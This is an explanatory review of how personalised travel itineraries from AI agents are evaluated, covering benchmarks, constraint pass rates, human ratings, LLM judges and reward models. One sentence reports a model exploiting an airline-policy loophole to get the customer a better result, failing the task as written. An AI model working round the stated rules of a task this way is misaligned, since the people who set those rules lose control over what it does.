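# Evaluating personalised plans made by AI agents: constraints, human ratings, LLM judges and reward models

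## Why a personalised plan is hard to mark

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a train timetable and using the results to choose its next step. Some tasks end in a plan, as when a traveller asks for three days in a city and the agent returns a day-by-day itinerary with transport, lodging, meals and visits. A plan is personalised to the extent that the agent has tailored it to the person who asked. Developers need to know how good such plans are so that they can compare agents and train better ones, but a plan's quality depends partly on who will take the trip. Nearly all the direct research on this problem concerns travel, although training schedules and meal plans would raise it too.

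### What a test can settle

Researchers usually compare agents on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring method. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, describes each task as having defined inputs and success criteria, with a grader (a program, a model or a person) that scores what the agent did. The grader often checks the outcome, which is the state of the agent's environment when it finishes. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

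Coding and web tasks suit this arrangement well. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, the agent receives a reported problem from a real Python project, and a program then runs the project's test suite. The agent passes only if the failing tests now succeed and no others have broken. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks in a web browser, scripts inspect the page where the agent finished and, if the task was to place an order, look for the order in the site's records. The verdict doesn't depend on who runs the checks or who wanted the bug fixed. Anthropic advises task writers that two experts, working separately, should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict.

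Suppose Ana and Ben each ask an agent to plan three days in Lisbon on the same budget. Plan P has seven stops a day and no repeats, while Plan Q has three stops a day and breakfast at the same café each morning. Both plans stay within budget and visit real places during opening hours. Ana prefers Q and Ben prefers P. Two experts who knew Lisbon perfectly could still disagree about which plan is better, because no fact about Lisbon would settle it. An evaluator could remove the ambiguity only by including Ana's or Ben's preferences in the task.

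Correctness checks miss some of what users want from code, too. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally try out language models, six annotators compared pairs of answers to coding prompts. They were told to set correctness aside and judge which answer better served a described person, and they marked such things as clarity, mental effort and fit with the person's way of working. Even on a well-specified task, a check can fail an answer that serves the user better. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The difference between code and plans is one of degree, since passing tests cover most of what a developer wants from a bug fix, whereas open museums and possible train connections cover rather little of what Ana wants from Lisbon.

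A personalised plan is hard to mark because one request can have many acceptable answers. In *From Feasibility to Desirability*, Dev, Sen and colleagues (2026) built five planning algorithms for a travel app, all bound by the same rules on opening hours, travel time and budget. All the itineraries were valid, but two algorithms' itineraries for the same trip shared only about 70% of their places on average, and fewer than 30% in roughly one comparison in ten. Two annotators then independently chose the better itinerary in each of 50 pairs. They agreed on 39, compared with about 25 expected from coin-flipping. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56. Some of the eleven disagreements may be due to carelessness and some to taste, and we can't tell which from kappa alone. Evidence from the app's earlier version points towards taste, since its users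 often judged itineraries very differently even when a hand-written formula had scored them similarly.

### Feasibility, general quality and fit

Judging feasibility, general quality and fit to the user separately removes some of the confusion about what makes a plan good. A plan is feasible if someone could carry it out, which means that its places exist and are open and its connections are possible. General quality covers what most people would want, such as short routes and sensible visit lengths. Fit to the user is how well the plan serves the person who asked for it. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with nearly 4,000 itineraries adapted from those of online travel agencies, uses this division and calls the three parts feasibility, rationality and personalisation. *TripScore* (2025) uses it too, and its scoring ensures that a plan that fails on feasibility can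 never outscore one that passes.

The same requirement can fall into different categories in different papers. Budget counts as general quality in *TripTailor*, as a personal preference in *TripScore* and as a condition of feasibility for Dev and colleagues. Repeats are a harder case, because a preference that many travellers share becomes a rule for all of them in two of the papers. One of the rationality rules in *TripTailor* forbids eating at the same restaurant twice, and Plan Q breaks it every morning after the first by returning to the café that Ana likes. Dev and colleagues make "no repeats" a hard constraint, like opening hours. If the café counts as a stop, their system could never offer Ana the plan she prefers.

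Dev and colleagues handle pace differently. Their scoring model gives a crowded schedule a higher mark if the traveller asked for a packed trip than if they asked for a relaxed one. This is the right approach for Ana and Ben, who disagree largely about whether to have seven stops or three.

Separate scores also show where plans fail. In *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 18 language models planned trips for travellers with written profiles. The strongest overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.88 out of 1 on feasibility and 0.90 on the traveller's explicit requirements. It scored 0.64 on preferences implied by the profile and 0.51 on a simulated trip, in which language models play the traveller and rate each activity. Comfort and pace scored lowest of the profile preferences, at 0.39. The average of the four main scores, 0.73, does not show that the itineraries were workable but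 tiring.

The size of that gap is uncertain. Chen and colleagues found a pace problem in 99% of the model's valid plans, but a rate that high may reflect a strict check as well as bad planning. They also call testing with real people a crucial next step, since no one took these trips.

### Who judges, and in what form

A first-person judgment of a plan comes from the person the agent made it for, while a third-person judgment comes from somebody else who works from a description of that person. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) makes this distinction and calls first-person evaluation by people of diverse backgrounds the gold standard for personalisation.

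A stranger's rating of a plan can differ a good deal from the user's own. In one of their experiments, crowd workers read a profile of a survey respondent and guessed which of two answers the respondent had given. The majority of three workers was right in 190 cases out of 300, or 63%, where random guessing would give 50%. The survey covered political and social opinions, and workers might well do better with a profile written for travel planning. Still, a stranger who scores Plan Q on Ana's behalf is predicting her opinion, and an evaluator should check that prediction before treating it as her opinion. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found a related problem when three annotators compared personalised chatbot answers with generic ones. The annotators' ratings correlated at only about 0.33, and the paper concludes that users should ideally judge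 quality themselves.

Any judge can mark plans pointwise or pairwise. Pointwise scoring gives a single plan a mark. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), for instance, uses a prompt to rate personalisation from 1 to 5 and checks budget and logistics separately. Pairwise scoring means choosing the better of two plans. Dev and colleagues collected 2,519 such choices from annotators. In a pairwise choice, the judge doesn't have to decide what a 4 means, but the result doesn't show whether the preferred plan is good, since Ana can prefer Q to P and dislike both.

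Two kinds of automatic evaluator can replace the human judge. An LLM judge is a large language model that rates or ranks outputs against stated criteria, usually with the scoring guide in its prompt (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*). Researchers train a reward model on recorded preferences so that it gives a higher number to the plan people preferred. Both make third-person judgments, however much information about Ana they have.

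### Reliability and validity

Reliability is agreement between repeated measurements, and validity is whether they measure what they are meant to measure. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight when you step on it three times in a row. A good scale is a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of fitness, and improving its springs would not change that.

A program that counts repeated restaurants is almost perfectly reliable, because it will find the same repeats in Plan Q today and next year. Its count is a valid measure of how varied the meals are, but not of how well the plan suits Ana. In her case, a better score for variety indicates a worse fit. Ana's own rating measures the right thing but is less reliable, since she might give Q a 5 on Monday and a 4 after a bad night.

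Psychologists developed much of the theory of measuring abstract qualities, because they study things like personality that nobody can observe directly. They call such a quality a construct. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which its scores support claims about the construct. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, because they may want it to work out their taxes, and don't much care how it does on any given mathematics benchmark.

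*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which 29 experts selected and coded from the proceedings of leading conferences up to 2024. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure appeared in 53.4% of the papers. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the papers a reader cannot easily tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

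These figures cover the whole field, not travel specifically. They are also somewhat uncertain, because most papers had one main reviewer, and where two people coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale like kappa's). But personalised planning is especially exposed to these weaknesses. People disagree about what "a good plan for Ana" means, and the idea has several parts. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such parts separately. Exact matching, the usual scoring method, doesn't help, because a plan for Lisbon has no correct answer to match. It appeared in 81.3% of the benchmarks, while human ratings appeared in 13.0% and LLM judges in 17.1%.

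The review's most relevant advice here is on subjective labels, where Bean and colleagues want benchmark designers to report how ratings vary between people instead of collapsing them into one number. If an evaluator pools Ana's vote with Ben's, plans P and Q tie. The tie reflects neither traveller's preference and would lead a developer to think the choice between the plans doesn't matter.

### The claim under examination

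Shen and colleagues claim that earlier approaches to evaluating travel plans do not scale and cannot fully evaluate a plan's overall quality or its fit to the user. Some researchers had fixed a set of consensus constraints in advance, conditions that a program can mark as met or not met, as in the TravelPlanner benchmark. Others had scored a small number of plans by hand, as in the work on TravelAgent, a planning assistant.

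A program can check ten thousand plans against a set of constraints almost as easily as ten, but writing a new rule for each new kind of wish scales badly. Scoring by hand takes more work with every plan, but it can suit the individual better. A fixed rule against repeats will always misjudge Plan Q for Ana, while a human rater could score it correctly if the rater is Ana or knows her tastes.

Shen and colleagues have evidence that meeting constraints is not the same as being a good plan. On 703 test requests, GPT-4o met all the feasibility and rationality constraints in 21.5% of its plans, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 14.4%. But the share of plans that met the constraints and also beat the human-made itinerary for the same request was nearly equal, at 7.5% for GPT-4o and 7.8% for DeepSeek-V3. If meeting the constraints were all that made a plan good, GPT-4o should have beaten the human-made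 itinerary more often than DeepSeek-V3. Both models are old, but this reasoning doesn't depend on how strong they were.

One plan "beat" another if either an LLM judge or a reward model preferred it, so the argument against constraints depends on how reliable those two evaluators are. Shen and colleagues checked them by hand on a sample. They could not have asked the travellers, because no real travellers were involved. A language model had written each request by working backwards from a finished itinerary.

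## Finding out what the user wants

An evaluator judging how well a plan suits Ana needs evidence of what she wants. Travel benchmarks seldom get this evidence from travellers. Most designers invent the preferences, which keeps scoring simple, and a few take them from real requests or past choices. The source limits what the evaluator can find out. If nobody recorded that Ana likes to return to the same café, no scoring method can credit a plan for taking her back there. A plan that includes a museum will lose marks for no good reason if a designer invented a dislike of museums for her.

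### Invented preferences

The simplest method is to draw conditions at random. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the 1,225 requests in *TravelPlanner* this way. They picked a departure city, a destination and dates at random, then added conditions to set the difficulty. An easy request has one traveller and a budget. A medium one has two to eight travellers and one further condition, drawn from a pool of cuisines, room types and room rules, such as those on pets or smoking. A hard one has three conditions, from a pool that also includes transport. GPT-4 then turned these parts into a natural-sounding message.

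Because the designers know every condition in the request, a program can check each one exactly, but no traveller wanted that combination of conditions. Twenty graduate students together wrote a plan for every request, and Xie and colleagues then reset each budget using the cost of the student's plan, since the original figure might have been too generous. The budget therefore controls how hard the task is and does not measure what a traveller would spend.

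Written personas cover tastes that a list of conditions leaves out. In *TripCraft*, Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues (2025) also assembled their 1,000 requests at random, but gave each one a persona with four parts: type of traveller (laid-back or adventurous), purpose of the trip, spending habits and preferred surroundings. They left out age, gender and education to avoid biasing the language model.

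Someone still has to decide what "laid-back" means for a plan. Chaudhuri and colleagues relied on reference plans written by 25 graduate students who were interns at their lab. From the three-day plans, they calculated how many attractions a day to expect, about 1.1 for laid-back travellers and 2.0 for adventurous ones, and used these figures to score agents' plans. By the students' standard, Plan Q's three stops a day are too many even for an adventurous traveller.

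*Trip+*, the benchmark in which language models rate simulated trips, has 11 profile templates, such as a slow-paced senior traveller and a student on a budget. The agent sees cues from the profile, and the same cues trigger scoring rules that it cannot see. For a relaxed pace, a plan gets full marks on one check if its busiest day has at most three attractions, half marks if it has four and nothing if it has five or more. For a dense pace, the limit for full marks is six. Plan P has seven stops, so it would get only half marks on this check, even though Ben wants seven.

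Chen and colleagues call the scores coarse design choices and explain that tourism research suggested what to measure but not where to set the thresholds. They want future work to calibrate the thresholds against satisfaction surveys and travellers' actual choices. Even with better thresholds, a profile of a few phrases would leave out most of the information needed to choose between two plans. Researchers call this weakness persona sparsity.

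*GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests planning for groups of simulated users, has a more lifelike format. Each user has a table of preferences in which the strong ones name a particular place or dish (must see the Forbidden City, refuses hotpot) and the weak ones name a category, such as museums. The rationale is that people tend to have a few specific wishes and many general tastes. That seems right, and a designer could use the format for real users, but the preferences in this benchmark, too, don't come from real people.

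### Requests written backwards from a plan

*TripTailor* starts from something real, the itineraries of online travel agencies, and derives the user's wishes from them. Shen and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They collected attractions, hotels, restaurants, trains and flights for 40 Chinese cities.
2. They selected detailed, highly rated itineraries for independent travellers. They gave each one a random departure city and date, filled in transport and missing meals from the database, and had a language model rewrite the result as a plan with a timetable.
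3. They gave a language model the finished plan, with its dates, hotel class, meal price range and total budget, and asked it to write the request that a user might have made. The prompt told the model to extract the user's interests directly from the itinerary, to describe them as types of activity without naming places, and to judge from the schedule whether the user wanted a relaxed, moderate or packed trip.
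4. A language model scored how well each request matched its plan. If the match was poor, they generated a new request, and if that one failed too, they dropped the plan. They also checked the test set by hand.

Suppose the itinerary is a three-day, €600 trip to Lisbon with a tile museum, a river cruise, seafood dinners and four stops a day. The request will then be for a three-day, €600 trip to Lisbon at a moderate pace, with decorative arts, a cruise and seafood. When a judge compares an agent's plan with the original itinerary, the original has everything the user asked for because the request describes it.

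So the reference plan has an advantage that no agent can have. This is an inference from how the benchmark was built, and Shen and colleagues did not measure the effect. The advantage probably affects how plans score on the rules as well as how the judges rate them. GPT-4o's plans kept to the meal price range only 44.0% of the time and to the budget 76.8%, and both limits come from the reference plan. The reward model has the same bias, because it learned to prefer the plan from which the request was written.

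This advantage doesn't guarantee that the reference plan wins. The request names no places, so a different plan can satisfy it equally well, and the LLM judges preferred o1-mini's plan to the reference in 23.2% of cases. The agents' options also always included the places in the reference plan. Because every agent faces the same disadvantage, the ranking of agents may still be sound. The main claim, that fewer than 10% of the models' itineraries reach human level, is more doubtful. On the judges' five-point scale, the real plans averaged 4.19 and o1-mini's averaged 3.68. Some of that gap may exist because people planned trips better than o1-mini did, and some because the requests describe the people's plans, but the study's design can't separate the two.

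A researcher could estimate the effect with little work by having a model write a new request from the *agent's* plan, then asking the judge to compare the same two plans against that request. If the agent's plan now wins much more often, the difference shows how much a plan gains from being the source of the request.

Shen and colleagues do list other limits. They accept that the requests tend to reflect a language model's preferences more than real behaviour, although the paper's introduction describes the data as pairs of "real user travel needs" and itineraries. They also note that all the trips are in China and that each request is a single message, whereas real travellers often start with less detail and add to it over several turns.

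### What real users type

The best evidence on how people ask for travel plans comes from the researchers behind *TripScore*, most of whom work for the travel company Trip.com Group. They run a web application in which a user picks a destination and a duration, and can then tick preferences from a list or type a request. With the users' consent, they analysed over 300,000 requests from one month:

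| What the user supplied | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Destination and duration only | 39.3% |
| Free text | 38.3% |
| Preferences ticked from the detailed list | 22.4% |

A benchmark of detailed checklists therefore resembles fewer than a quarter of these requests. A high score shows that an agent can follow detailed instructions. But most of these users didn't give instructions in that form, so the agent had to guess what they wanted, which the benchmark doesn't test.

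I would not rely on the exact percentages. They come from one application, and a chat window without tick-boxes would produce a different split. They are also percentages of requests rather than users, so a person who tried twenty variations of a trip counts twenty times. Some of the free text must contain strict conditions, such as a budget. A user who sends a bare request may still have preferences that they didn't enter.

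The benchmark has two tracks. The larger, TripScore-M, has 4,593 requests in which real users gave only a destination and a duration. The researchers then added preferences from a fixed list covering budget, pace, physical effort and types of attraction. This lets them test whether an agent responds to a stated preference, but the preferences are invented, and they are assigned to the users who said least about what they wanted. When the researchers fitted their scoring formula to travel experts' choices, the multiplier on preferences was 0.10 for this track and 1.40 for the free-text track. This may mean that the experts cared little about the added preferences, although the two tracks also measure preferences by different methods.

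TripScore-F keeps users' requests as they wrote them. Some users want to fit a trip around a meeting, others list attractions day by day, and others want a theme such as Harry Potter. Of the sources described so far, it is the only one whose requests came from people with a reason to travel. But it is small, with 277 requests, of which 219 form the test set. The researchers attribute this to the cost of expert checks and privacy filtering, and to the need to drop requests for attractions missing from their database.

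The filters also change who is in the sample. The researchers removed requests of under ten words as too simple, and reviewers then took out those they considered nonsensical or prohibitively difficult. The remaining requests over-represent people who know what they want and can explain it. The researchers also rightly deleted account details to protect privacy, so nobody can ask the person who wanted the Harry Potter trail whether the plan was any good.

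An agent can use past choices to learn about users who type very little. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) has 11,400 cases from a large Chinese travel platform, with an average of 39.8 past behaviours per case. The agent has to infer the user's preferences from this history and write a plan without asking any questions. These records of real behaviour can include habits that the user would never think to mention, but they don't include the reasons for them. Someone who always books hotels near the station may like trains, or may have an employer who pays for the room.

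### Whether the preferences exist yet

*How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt an assumption made by every source so far, that users already have preferences and the designer only needs to collect them. In the summer of 2024, the researchers interviewed eight frequent travellers aged 21 to 38. Each described how they had planned recent trips, then thought aloud while planning a trip they had in mind with two AI tools, Gemini and Tripadvisor's trip planner, spending about half an hour on each. The researchers also interviewed nine travel agents, whose experience ranged from two to more than forty years, about how they work with clients.

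They sorted the factors that shape a plan into three groups. External factors come from the destination, such as the whale-watching season that led one traveller to move her dates. Internal factors come from the traveller, and integrative factors come from how the parts of the plan fit together. An integrative preference is hard to state in advance because it depends on the rest of the plan. One traveller told the tool he was interested in museums and had no reason to mention a limit, but he objected when it scheduled four museum visits in three days.

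Sun and colleagues also identified 11 things that people do with constraints and preferences while planning. Four of these reveal what people want: stating their wishes, discovering them by looking at examples, inferring them from past trips, and refining vague ones. A single-message benchmark request covers only stating them, which the travellers found difficult. One said, "sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask". Another had a sense of the hotels she liked but couldn't describe them in keywords, so she preferred to browse until she recognised one.

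The same woman was planning a trip to Japan when she saw a picture of red maple leaves and began searching for places where the autumn colour would last until her visit. A mother looking for child-friendly restaurants ruled one out after reading a review that complained about the noise, because she thought the noise would scare her child. Neither woman would have mentioned these preferences on a form filled in at the start.

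The travel agents seem to expect this. They send out forms, which clients often leave incomplete, and rely on conversation instead. One always asks about memorable moments on earlier trips. When some clients described a dinner in Paris, she concluded that food mattered to them. A booking history might include the same dinner, but not that they were still talking about it. Histories can also mislead. Two of the travellers were each returning to a city they knew. One wanted to revisit old places and the other wanted to avoid them, a difference an AI agent could not detect from their past visits alone.

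These observations agree with older research on consumers. In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (1998), which Sun and colleagues cite, Bettman, Luce and Payne argued that people often lack well-defined preferences and construct them while choosing, using methods that depend on the task. If so, the options people see help determine what they come to want.

The interviews alone can't establish that. The woman who saw the maple leaves may have formed a new preference, or the picture may have reminded her of an old one. The difference matters to an evaluator because better questions beforehand could bring out a forgotten preference only if it already existed. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to record people's wishes, show different options to different groups and check whether the groups' wishes diverged. Sun and colleagues did not do this. They also studied few travellers,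 who came from their own institution, and none of them took a trip that the tools had planned. The AI tools are more than two years old, so the complaints about them may be out of date, but people probably still find it difficult to say what they want.

I think the evidence is strong enough to conclude that a user's first message doesn't contain all their preferences. It doesn't show how many of the others the user is already aware of. Ana may have known for years that she likes having a regular café, or she may find out when she reads Plan Q.

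### Choosing a source

The choice depends on the claim the evaluation has to support. If the claim is only that an agent obeys explicit conditions, random conditions are enough, and they are easy to generate and can be checked exactly. If the claim is that an agent serves the users of a particular product, the requests should come from that product's logs in the same proportions, including the short and vague ones, with no preferences added.

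Testing whether plans fit individual users requires real users. A reasonable procedure is to recruit people who have a trip coming up and ask each of them what they want before they see any plans. The evaluator then shows them two or three contrasting plans and lets them revise their answers. These plans should not come from the agents under test, or the users' wishes may drift towards what those agents produce. Users' past choices can also help if users can correct the conclusions drawn from them, as Sun and colleagues recommend for planning tools. The evaluator should keep both the original and revised answers, give every agent the same set, and ask the same people to judge the agents' plans.

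Whichever source the evaluator uses, whoever writes the request should not have seen the plan with which the agents will compete. Each source also has a typical failure, and a small test can usually reveal it:

| Source of preferences | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Conditions drawn at random | The combinations seldom occur in real requests |
| Request written from the reference plan | Agents beat the reference much more often when the request comes from someone who hasn't seen it |
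| Preferences attached to a real trip | Judges pick the same plan after the preferences have been swapped |
| Written persona or profile | People who match the profile disagree about which plan is better |
| Real free-text requests | Agents score very differently on the requests that the filters removed |
| Past choices | Predictions get worse when the purpose of the trip or the company changes |
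| Wishes stated before seeing any options | Users change their answers after looking at a few plans |

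## Writing constraints a program can check, and what they miss

Once an evaluator has a record of what a traveller wants, the easiest way to test a plan is to turn that record into constraints and have a program check them. The best-known constraints of this kind come from TravelPlanner, the benchmark that builds its requests from randomly drawn conditions. The first agents tested on it failed nearly all of its requests, but later systems passed nearly all of them, so it is a good case for examining how well a high score on constraints reflects the quality of a plan.

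### How TravelPlanner marks a plan

Xie and colleagues divided their 1,225 requests into nine groups, by difficulty and trip length (three, five or seven days). A three-day trip visits one city, while a seven-day trip visits three. They used 45 requests for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for the final test.

The agent works in a sandbox, a closed database that doesn't change between runs. The database holds about four million records, nearly all of them flights, and the agent has six tools for searching cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. In the "two-stage" mode, the agent has to find the information before it plans. In the easier "sole-planning" mode, it receives the information and only has to plan. The mode matters when comparing scores, since GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of test requests in two-stage mode and 4.4% in sole-planning mode.

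Agents write their plans in ordinary language, which a simple script can't check, so GPT-4-Turbo first extracts the transport, meals, attractions and accommodation from each plan into a fixed structure. Scripts then test the result against 13 constraints. Eight are "commonsense" constraints, which apply to every plan although the request doesn't mention them, and five are "hard" constraints, which come from the request.

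| Constraint | What the plan must do |
|---|---|
| *Commonsense* | |
| Within sandbox | Use only places and services in the database |
| Complete information | Leave out nothing essential, such as a night's accommodation |
| Within current city | Keep each day's activities in that day's city |
| Reasonable city route | Move between cities in a sensible order |
| Diverse restaurants | Never repeat a restaurant |
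| Diverse attractions | Never repeat an attraction |
| Non-conflicting transport | Avoid clashes, such as flying one way while driving one's own car |
| Minimum nights | Stay as long as each accommodation requires |
| *Hard* | |
| Budget | Cost no more than the stated total |
| Room rule | Respect needs such as pets, smoking or young children |
| Room type | Book the kind of room requested |
| Cuisine | Include the requested cuisines |
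| Transport | Avoid flights, or avoid driving, if asked |

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent travel benchmark, criticises the extraction step because it makes the score depend on a language model as well as on the scripts. If GPT-4-Turbo overlooks the hotel in a plan, the scripts will fail the plan for not having one.

### Micro and macro pass rates

Xie and colleagues report two rates for each group of constraints:

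micro pass rate = constraints met, over all plans ÷ constraints that apply, over all plans

macro pass rate = plans that meet all their constraints ÷ all plans

Suppose two plans have ten constraints each, and one meets all ten while the other meets eight. The micro rate is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the macro rate is 50%. TravelPlanner's main metric, the final pass rate, is the share of plans that meet all commonsense and hard constraints.

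Macro rates fall quickly because a plan must meet every constraint to pass, and the chances of meeting each one multiply. If a plan has 13 constraints and the agent independently meets each one 95% of the time, the chance of meeting them all is 0.95 to the power of 13, or about 51%. At 99% per constraint it is 88%, and at 80% it is under 6%. To pass nine plans in ten, the agent would have to meet each constraint about 99.2% of the time. Easy requests have only nine constraints (the eight commonsense ones and the budget), so an agent that meets each one 95% of the time would meet them all 63% of the time.

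Real failures aren't independent. If every constraint had a 95% pass rate and all the failures fell in the same 5% of plans, the macro rate would also be 95%. If no plan broke more than one constraint, each of the 13 constraints would rule out a different 5% of plans, and the macro rate would be 35%. The micro rate is therefore a poor guide to how many plans a traveller could use.

The micro rate can fall while the final pass rate rises. In one experiment in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, the basic planner met 88.9% of commonsense constraints (the micro rate), but only 35% of its plans met all eight (the macro rate). A refinement step lowered the micro rate to 81.1% and left the macro rate at 35%, but the final pass rate rose from 25% to 35%.

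A macro rate also can't exceed the pass rate of the hardest constraint. GPT-4-Turbo met the minimum-nights rule in 29% to 37% of its sole-planning test plans, depending on difficulty, so its commonsense macro rate couldn't have been higher than that even if it had met every other commonsense constraint. Anyone who wants to know why an agent failed needs the rate for each constraint. Those rates also need careful reading, because the OSU NLP Group explains on the benchmark's project page that its hard-constraint rates exclude plans that used places outside the sandbox or left out key information. The scripts can't look up the price of a hotel that doesn't exist.

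### From 0.6% to nearly 100%

The first large improvement came from LLM-Modulo, a framework in which external programs check a draft plan and send the errors back to the model, which tries again. This raised GPT-4-Turbo's final pass rate to 20.6%. With o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the rate reached about 65%.

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal solver to do the planning, which is software that takes variables and conditions and either finds values that satisfy every condition or proves that none exist. The language model lists the steps needed to express the request as formal conditions, then turns each step into code. The solver finds a plan, and the model puts it into words. With Claude 3 Opus, this method passed 93.9% of the test requests.

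Later papers usually quote a higher figure, 97%. Hao and colleagues obtained it with GPT-4 by adding a step in which the model converts the request into a fixed set of fields, such as budget and room type. They left this step out of their main comparison because explaining the fields gives the model more information about the problem than other methods provide.

The highest score came from search rather than a solver. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash write a set of candidate plans, and a program scored each one and described its violations in words. The model then analysed the faults in the role of a critic and rewrote the plan in the role of an author. Better plans were more likely to advance to the next round, and the search stopped when a plan passed or the model had written about 800 candidates. Gemini 1.5 Pro then attempted the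 few requests still unsolved. In sole-planning mode, the two models together produced passing plans for all 180 validation requests and 999 of the 1,000 test requests.

Gemini 1.5 Flash passed 5.6% of the validation requests with a single attempt. With up to 800 separate attempts, and the program picking out any that passed, it reached only 55.6%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the separate attempts did badly because the request doesn't state the commonsense rules, such as returning to the departure city and never eating at the same restaurant twice. Their method learned these rules from the feedback. In a test of the method's components, adding the written feedback raised the pass rate from 76.1% to 91.1%.

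This is a sensible way to make plans, since a travel company could run the same checks before showing a plan to a customer. But the near-perfect score shows only that a search can satisfy a known set of rules when it can check plans against them repeatedly. It doesn't show that the model would have worked out for itself that Ana needs to get home, let alone that she likes to return to the same café.

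More recent results are also high, although they cover only the validation set. *TriFlow* (2025) passed 91.1% with GPT-4o. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026), which plans transport, lodging, meals and attractions in parallel under a shared budget, passed 94.4% in sole-planning mode and 91.7% in two-stage mode. But the refined planner in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, from November 2026, passed only 35% in one experiment and 45% in another. The score depends heavily on the checking and searching that researchers build around the model.

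Success on TravelPlanner doesn't always carry over to other benchmarks. In *Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues compared several methods on three benchmarks. One method, which combines a language model with a solver, passed 91.7% of TravelPlanner's validation requests but only 1.3% on ChinaTravel, which has requests written by people and checks the timing of every activity. The underlying model was also different, but that probably can't explain so large a drop. Part of the reason may be that TravelPlanner's requests are easy to interpret. When Zhang, Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4o just to list the constraints in them, it was right 99.89% of the time.

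They also observed that plans made with solvers are often "technically valid yet practically implausible", with activities that fit together badly in space and time. They didn't count how often this happened, but the constraints show how it could happen.

### Poor plans that pass

None of TravelPlanner's 13 constraints concerns the distance between stops within a city, the time of day or the length of a visit. A plan could send Ana across Lisbon and back before lunch without lowering its score.

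Shen and colleagues measured such detours in *TripTailor* as the straight-line distance between consecutive stops. Plans by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini averaged 17.1 to 18.3 km, compared with 7.3 km for the real itineraries. The comparison slightly favours the real itineraries, because Shen and colleagues filled in any missing meals with restaurants near the previous stop. But the gap is just as clear for attractions alone, at 15.9 to 17.2 km compared with 5.8 km.

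These averages cover all the plans, including those that failed, so we can't tell from them how many passing plans had poor routes. But Shen and colleagues left route length out of their pass-or-fail rules because it has no standard answer, so a plan with a terrible route can still pass.

Their second piece of evidence is a hand-written "workflow", a fixed sequence of steps. It chooses transport, uses a language model to rank attractions by the user's preferences, drafts an itinerary, then adds nearby restaurants and a central hotel. In the table, the two middle columns give the share of plans that an LLM judge or a reward model preferred to the human-made itinerary. The last column counts only plans that passed every rule and were preferred by at least one of the two evaluators.

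| System | Passed all rules | Preferred by LLM judge | Preferred by reward model | Passed and preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow with GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 15.8% | 11.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 21.5% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked directly | at most 6.7% | 5.0% | 10.1% | 1.0% |

The workflow's plans passed almost three times as often as GPT-4o's, but the LLM judge preferred them only slightly more often than GPT-4o's, and the reward model only about half as often. Shen and colleagues conclude that better compliance did not make the plans notably more personalised. Dividing the final column by the first gives the share of passing plans that also beat the human itinerary. This was about 26% for the workflow and 35% for GPT-4o, which is consistent with their conclusion.

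That conclusion needs qualifying because the workflow ran on a smaller model. Compared with asking the same model directly, the workflow raised the LLM judge's preference rate from 5.0% to 15.8%, but it made little difference to the reward model's results. The workflow may well have made the plans suit users better, though the two evaluators differ on how much. The figures show that pass rates are a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

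A single rule also accounts for much of the workflow's lead. Its restaurants fell within the requested price range in 98.6% of plans, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4o. The sandbox's restaurant search accepts a price range, so a workflow that uses this search can satisfy the rule with hardly any planning.

### Good plans that fail

Plan Q breaks TravelPlanner's rule on diverse restaurants as well as TripTailor's. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently, and describe their criteria as their own consensus. That is a reasonable way to start a benchmark, but a second breakfast at a favourite café lowers the final pass rate as much as a hotel that doesn't exist.

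Budgets raise a similar problem. Suppose Ana asks for a trip under €600, and an agent offers one for €612 because it includes a river cruise she would love. She might be willing to pay the extra €12. Shen and colleagues note that plans with small overruns can still be very good, and want evaluators to treat constraints as flexible. But another traveller may have exactly €600 in the bank. A program can't distinguish these cases unless somebody has asked the traveller how firm the limit is. In TravelPlanner nobody could ask, because the budget came from the cost of a student's reference plan.

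More detailed rules help with some of these errors but create others. *WorldTravel* (2026), a set of 150 tasks in five European cities, turns practical difficulties into limits on time and cost that a program can check. For example, it treats places with many stairs and no lift as unsuitable for older people and children. This rule will help some travellers, but it will also mark down a plan that takes a fit 70-year-old up a bell tower she wants to climb.

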